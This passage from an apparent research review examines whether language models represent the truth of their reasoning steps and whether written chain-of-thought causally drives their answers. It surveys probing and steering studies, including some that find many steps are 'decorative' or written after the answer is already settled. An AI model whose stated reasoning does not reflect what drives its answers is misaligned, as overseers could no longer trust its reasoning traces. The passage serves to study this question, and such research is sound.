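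Kim and colleagues think those other heads bring in knowledge about the words, which interferes with the reasoning. In "All pilots are people; all people are blond; therefore, all pilots are", replacing "pilots" should not affect the model's preference for "blond" over "people". Such a replacement made almost no difference when the terms were letters, but with real words it roughly halved the odds of the right answer on average, although the effect varied widely. An association between particular words could cause this just as well as a judgement that a premise is false, so those heads need not be checking truth.

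### The objection that a flexible enough mapping fits any algorithm

To find a variable such as $T_A$ with interchange interventions, researchers often train a mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an unrestricted mapping can match nearly any algorithm to nearly any network that gives the right outputs. The proof requires, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that every output is reachable from some activation in each layer.

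The reason is roughly that if every input leaves a distinct activation, a sufficiently complex mapping can identify both inputs from their activations. It can then compute the algorithm's answer after the swap and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. Every prediction comes true because the mapping itself computes the answers.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, using sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. With a complex mapping, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. If such complex mappings are allowed, a successful set of swaps is no evidence that a model computes with truth values.

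One answer is to allow only linear mappings, which can do less of the computation themselves. In the same experiments, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success during training roughly followed the model's ability. But this approach assumes that models store such variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a mapping should be.

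Another answer is to test the mapping on new cases. The mapping that Sutter and colleagues learned mostly failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training data. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) builds on this point. It accepts that a network may implement almost any algorithm in a minimal sense, but argues that an algorithm explains a system well only if it predicts what the system will do in new situations. Its example is a child who sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both are matched or both are mismatched. If the child fails when arrows replace the faces, we should doubt that the child was using a general idea of sameness. Likewise, a truth variable found in sentences like "A is true" should also work for "Paris is in France" if it represents truth in general.

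Linear mappings can also give misleading results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained them to find a rule that English does not have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. In Pythia 1B, swapping the supposed variable shifted the verb between "is" and "are". The model has one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and an unrelated one that controls the number of the verb, and the mapping had combined them. Unlike the illusion Makelov and colleagues described, this error does not require a direction that is dormant in normal use.

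A more plausible variable had the same problem. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store whether it needs to carry a one. A linear mapping seemed to find this variable, and swapping in the value from 18 + 11, which needs no carrying, tended to change the answer from 91 to 81. But removing the two dimensions the mapping used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. The model could evidently add without them, though other components may have made up for part of the loss.

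For truth, the corresponding danger is that a mapping could combine a direction that separates true premises from false ones with another that favours the answer "true". Such a mapping would pass the first two rows of the table for $T_A$ but should fail the last two, where the premise changes and the answer must stay the same. There are no such cases for the carrying variable, because removing a carry always lowers the sum by ten.

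Fixing the truth direction in advance, using unrelated statements, makes a search less likely to combine two directions. But Sutter and colleagues point out that a direction found by a probe might still happen to steer an unrelated output.

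## Written reasoning: does the answer depend on the steps the model represents as true?

When a model writes out its reasoning, all later steps can use its conclusions as text, even those that only its late layers had represented. The model can therefore chain many inferences without carrying a truth value from one to the next. This may partly explain why written steps reduce the content effect in syllogisms.

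A truth value could still matter by affecting what the model does with a step after writing it. Suppose a box holds 3 red and 4 blue pens at 2 euros each, and a model working out the total price has written "3 + 4 = 6". It can keep the step and answer 12 euros, correct it and answer 14, or ignore it and add up the pens again later, which also gives 14. If the model represents the step as false, that may be why it doesn't answer 12.

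### Changing the words of a step

The simplest test of faithfulness is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into the reasoning or cut it short. The answer often stayed the same, according to *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026). This suggests that some written steps don't affect the answer.

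But an inserted mistake is a false step, and a model that checks its steps should not build on it. In the pen problem, a model that doesn't use its written steps and a model that detects the error both answer 14. An unchanged answer can therefore mean either that the model did not use the written steps or that it used its representation of the inserted step as false.

Models trained to reason at length before answering mostly recover from mistakes inserted into their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, false mathematical facts and other disturbances into the reasoning of nine models, using only problems the models had already solved. Most models still got nearly all the answers right. About 15 percent of sentences in undisturbed reasoning express doubt, with phrases such as "wait"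 or "let me check". This share rose right after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Some of this doubt is a reaction to unfamiliar text rather than to falsehood. One model wrote "Wait" before confirming an inserted step that was correct but came from another model. Paraphrasing a model's own correct steps in a more assertive style halved later expressions of doubt and lowered accuracy more consistently than inserting errors did.

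### Scoring each step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much single steps influence the answer. They changed the numbers in a step by 1 to 3 and made the model answer immediately. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also changed, because a step that repeats an earlier result would otherwise look useless. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports this kind of redundancy. Models recovered the answer from other steps after researchers disturbed an important one.

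Let $p(C,s)$ be the probability of the model's eventual answer after earlier steps $C$ and step $s$, with a prime for altered numbers. The score is

$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac12\Big(|p(C,s) - p(C,s')| + |p(C',s) - p(C',s')|\Big)$$

Suppose altering the step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.10 when they are altered too. The score is then (0.02 + 0.40)/2 = 0.21. Zhao and colleagues call steps with almost no influence "decorative". On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or lower, as did about 35 percent of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30 percent of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Many of these low-scoring steps were calculations, and some checked earlier results.

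Because the model has to answer immediately after each step, the score misses any effect a step has through later steps. A step such as "Let x be the number of pens" may be essential to the solution without changing the immediate answer. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of the steps was deleted, which supports the claim that many of them are dispensable. However, the model had the deleted steps in its context when it wrote the remaining ones.

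The researchers also looked for a direction that controls whether a model uses a step. They computed it by taking the average activation of steps scoring at least 0.9 and subtracting the average activation of steps scoring zero. The first test used cases where the model had answered correctly despite a false step. They added the direction to that step to make the model follow it. The second test used cases where a false step had misled the model, and they subtracted the direction to make the model ignore the step. The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped on MATH, at the best layer for each method. The directions came from a different set of problems.

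| Model | Follow the step: random push | Follow the step: direction | Ignore the step: random push | Ignore the step: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.0 | 49.8 | 30.2 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0 | 14.0 | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron 1.5B | 21.5 | 59.5 | 44.6 | 56.3 |

The results for Qwen are clear. For the other two models, a random push is nearly as good at making them ignore a step, presumably because it garbles the step. In the first test, any wrong answer counted as a success, even one that did not follow from the false step.

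Whether a model uses a step can depend on a direction in its activations, but Zhao and colleagues labelled the steps by influence, not truth. Adding the direction also raised the model's attention to the step by 193 percent on average, so the direction may simply make the step more prominent. They did not test whether steps that a truth probe classifies as false lie towards the "ignore" end of this direction, as we would expect if the model chose which steps to use by whether it represents them as true.

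### Changing the activations and leaving the words alone

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used a stricter measure of success. They gave Qwen3-4B lists of facts about invented names and asked questions that take two to six lookups. The model wrote down the name it reached at each lookup. In a second copy of the prompt, they changed one fact so that a step led to a different name. They then copied the new name's layer 8 activations into the original run and counted a success only if the model gave the answer that follows from the new name.

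Swapping the activations worked in 76.9 percent of cases, compared with 11.3 percent when Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane copied them to a random place. Changing the written name itself worked in 88.2 percent. They conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the written steps. The gap could also exist because their swap was incomplete, since later tokens could still pick up the original name from the layers below the eighth.

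This is good evidence that a model's answer can depend on its written steps, but not that the model checks whether those steps are true. The edited step contradicted a fact in the prompt, yet the model built on it in nearly nine out of ten cases. Its reasoning was faithful because it continued from whatever name the step contained, which requires only copying and lookup. A model that rejected false steps would have scored lower on this test. The fixed format gave the model little opportunity to reject the step, and the researchers did not probe whether the model represented it as false.

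Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, tried to block the path from the reasoning to the answer. They replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with those from a run without reasoning, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the answer ($\Delta_r$). As a control, they did the same at random other tokens ($\Delta_c$). Apart from safeguards for very small drops, their mediation index is

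$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_r - \Delta_c)}{\Delta_r + \Delta_c}$$

Drops of 3 and 1 would give an index of 0.5. On ten questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the index stayed below 0.01. On 20 school arithmetic problems from the benchmark GSM8K, it averaged 0.37 and ranged from 0 to 0.87. The researchers report that the index tended to be higher on problems with more intermediate calculation.

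The TruthfulQA prompts contained no reasoning, only the words "Let's think step by step", so the answer had no written steps to depend on. The result therefore can't show that models ignore their reasoning when the question is about truth. The replacement activations may also have revealed the answer, because the researchers describe copying them from the same positions in the shorter prompt, which has the answer where the longer one has the instruction to think. The arithmetic prompts did include worked solutions, but these came from the dataset, not from the model, which was DialoGPT-large, an early chatbot.

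Qwen3-4B had an index of zero at every layer on a third benchmark, StrategyQA, even though Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that it relies heavily on its steps in lookup tasks. The index evidently depends on the task and method as well as the model. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also warn that the index may be low at one layer only because the model has already moved the information to other tokens.

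### Steps written after the model has settled on an answer

Some steps have no influence because they come after the model has settled on its answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) converted activations at the end of each step into word probabilities. They treated a model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and measured how often commitment matched whether the text had already stated that answer. If a model commits at step 3 of 10 but states the answer only at step 10, the two match at steps 1, 2 and 10, which is 30 percent agreement. Average agreement across nine models and seven benchmarks was 61.9 percent.

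In 58 percent of the mismatches they detected, the model went on writing while its commitment barely changed. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy about the same. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) similarly found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. A false step inserted after the model has settled would have no effect whether or not the model represented it as false, so an experiment on truth representations has to insert it earlier.

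Li and colleagues also ran an ablation, but it does not test truth directions. They took the direction that the model's output matrix assigns to the answer word and subtracted $\alpha$ times the activation's component along it. This direction makes the model write a particular word, such as "B". Even if the answer were the word "True", the direction would make the model write "True", not represent a statement as true. The intervention switched answers between right and wrong in up to 55 percent of cases (11 of the 20 problems in that setting). They tried values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 and reported the strongest effect. Only $\alpha = 1$ is a true ablation, because it removes the component exactly. At $\alpha = 10$, a component of 2 becomes −18, which pushes the model strongly away from the answer word. The result confirms that the direction can affect the answer, but it is not evidence that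 the model evaluates its steps.

### Do models represent their own mistakes?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model's intermediate answers are correct. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, probes tested on the kind of problem they were trained on had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 on two sets of maths problems and 0.67 on logic problems. Probes trained on maths scored 0.56 and 0.63 on logic. This is only weak evidence that the model represents correctness differently in the two subjects, because even the probe trained on logic does poorly on logic.

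The probes could predict to some extent whether an intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written it. The researchers used up to 24 percent fewer tokens, without losing accuracy, by stopping the model once a probe gave a high probability that its answer was correct. They infer that models represent correctness but make poor use of it. However, the probes read the last layer, and information there can affect later tokens only through the choice of the next word, such as "Wait", unless earlier layers also represent it.

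Yuan and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a whole piece of reasoning would end in a wrong answer. It scored 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B and tended to rate wrong attempts as more error-prone than correct attempts at the same problem, so it was detecting more than problem difficulty. They then removed the error direction while the model reasoned. Accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points, and it fell by 6 points in the smaller model at the strongest setting. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". *ChainSearch* (2026) likewise reports that correctness is readable in an arithmetic task but that steering along it does not consistently improve results.

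If a model relies on its truth representation to catch mistakes, however, erasing that representation should lower its accuracy, not raise it. If the model has written "3 + 4 = 6" and represents the step as false, the erasure does not change the 6 to a 7, but it should make the model less likely to catch the mistake. The full ablation raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points, which is mild evidence against such reliance, though other copies of the signal may remain. Yuan and colleagues did not measure how often the models went back to correct a step.

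One of the paper's figures also fits poorly with the claim that the signal has no effect. On problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved only some of the time, subtracting half of the error direction raised accuracy from 33 to 47 percent. The percentages suggest a sample of about 15 problems, so the gain may be only two more correct answers.

### Steering a model towards or away from backtracking

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures the more relevant effect by steering models along a confidence direction just after they proposed an answer. When that answer was wrong but the model was able to find the right one, steering towards confidence made it recover less often, and steering away from confidence made it recover slightly more often. Overall accuracy hardly changed, partly because models steered towards confidence were at least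 as good at keeping correct answers.

We would expect this pattern if an internal assessment affected whether the model revises its work. But confidence in an answer is not the same as the truth of a step, and a model can be confident for reasons unrelated to the step it has just written.

Other interventions act on backtracking more directly. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) identifies a direction that makes a reasoning model write "Wait" more often, though the direction does not fully explain when models backtrack. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that switching off a few attention heads stops a model trained for a single task from verifying its answer. The researchers found some of these heads by how strongly they attend to the target, so the model may be comparing two tokens without using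 a general representation of truth.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, combined inserted errors with steering. They put arithmetic mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. Three DeepSeek-R1 models openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6 percent of the GSM8K problems, but in 55 to 78 percent they gave the right final answer after reasoning that ended with a wrong result. This silent recovery also occurred when the researchers hid the question, which counts against the simplest explanation, that the model solved the problem again from the question.

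Models rarely recover like this from their own mistakes. The proportions that Phan and colleagues report for ordinary GSM8K runs imply that when the reasoning ended with a wrong result, the final answer was right only about 5 to 11 percent of the time. One likely reason is that inserted mistakes are easy to detect, while a model's own mistakes tend to occur where it lacks the knowledge to detect them.

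Phan and colleagues computed a "critique" direction as the difference in average activations between final answers after a silent recovery and final answers after correct reasoning. Adding the direction raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K problems with inserted errors from 77 to nearly 90 percent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50 percent. These results call for some caution because the same model's accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems is 96 percent in one of their experiments and 57.7 percent, before any steering, in another.

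The effect on recovery is large, but the direction comes from the final answer, and the researchers add it throughout the run. Adding it could make the model more critical of everything it has written without changing how it represents the false step. In line with this, steering towards criticism helped models find errors in other solutions and sometimes made Qwen3-4B reject correct solutions.

### Changing the truth value of one false step

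None of these studies changes only the represented truth value of the false step and then checks whether the model builds on it. An experimenter could do this with the pen problem. They would first find the truth direction from measurements at the last token of unrelated true and false steps in written reasoning. They would then insert "3 + 4 = 6" before the model has settled on an answer, and keep the cases where a probe classifies the step as false and the model then answers 14.

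If the probe outputs "false" but the model still answers 12, the model represents the error without acting on it, and the experimenter can see this without intervening. In the remaining cases, the experimenter would replace the value along the truth direction with the value from a run that contains "3 + 4 = 7", while leaving the 6 in the text unchanged.

| After the change, the model | Most likely meaning |
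|---|---|
| Builds on the 6 and answers 12 | The truth value affects whether the model uses the step |
| Corrects the step as before and answers 14 | The model detects the error in another way, or the direction is a by-product |
| Stops writing "Wait" but still answers 14 | The value affects whether the model announces a correction, but not the calculation |
| Gives some other answer | The change has damaged the activation |

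The first outcome would need controls similar to those in the Tarn experiment. The model should still say 6 when asked which total the step gives, and it should still correct a second false step that the experimenter has left alone. If it no longer corrects the second step either, the change has made the model less critical in general, as subtracting the critique direction might.

In the reverse experiment, the text contains the correct step "3 + 4 = 7", and the experimenter replaces the model's internal truth value for that step with the value from the false step. A model that uses the truth value should recheck the sum even though nothing in the text is wrong. It will probably find that 7 was right, so the effect would appear in the backtracking rather than in the answer.

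Even the first outcome would be consistent with a model that uses truth only to select what enters an inference, because the model needs only the number 6 to multiply it by 2.

Testing steps of varying difficulty would be better than using a single kind of sum. A model can add 3 and 4 again at any later token, so it might answer 14 even if it normally relies on the truth value. It is less likely to redo a long multiplication, but it may also fail to represent the mistake. Qwen3-4B is a convenient model to start with, because it openly corrected the inserted errors in 82 percent of the harder MATH500 problems, and a fall from that level would be easy to detect.
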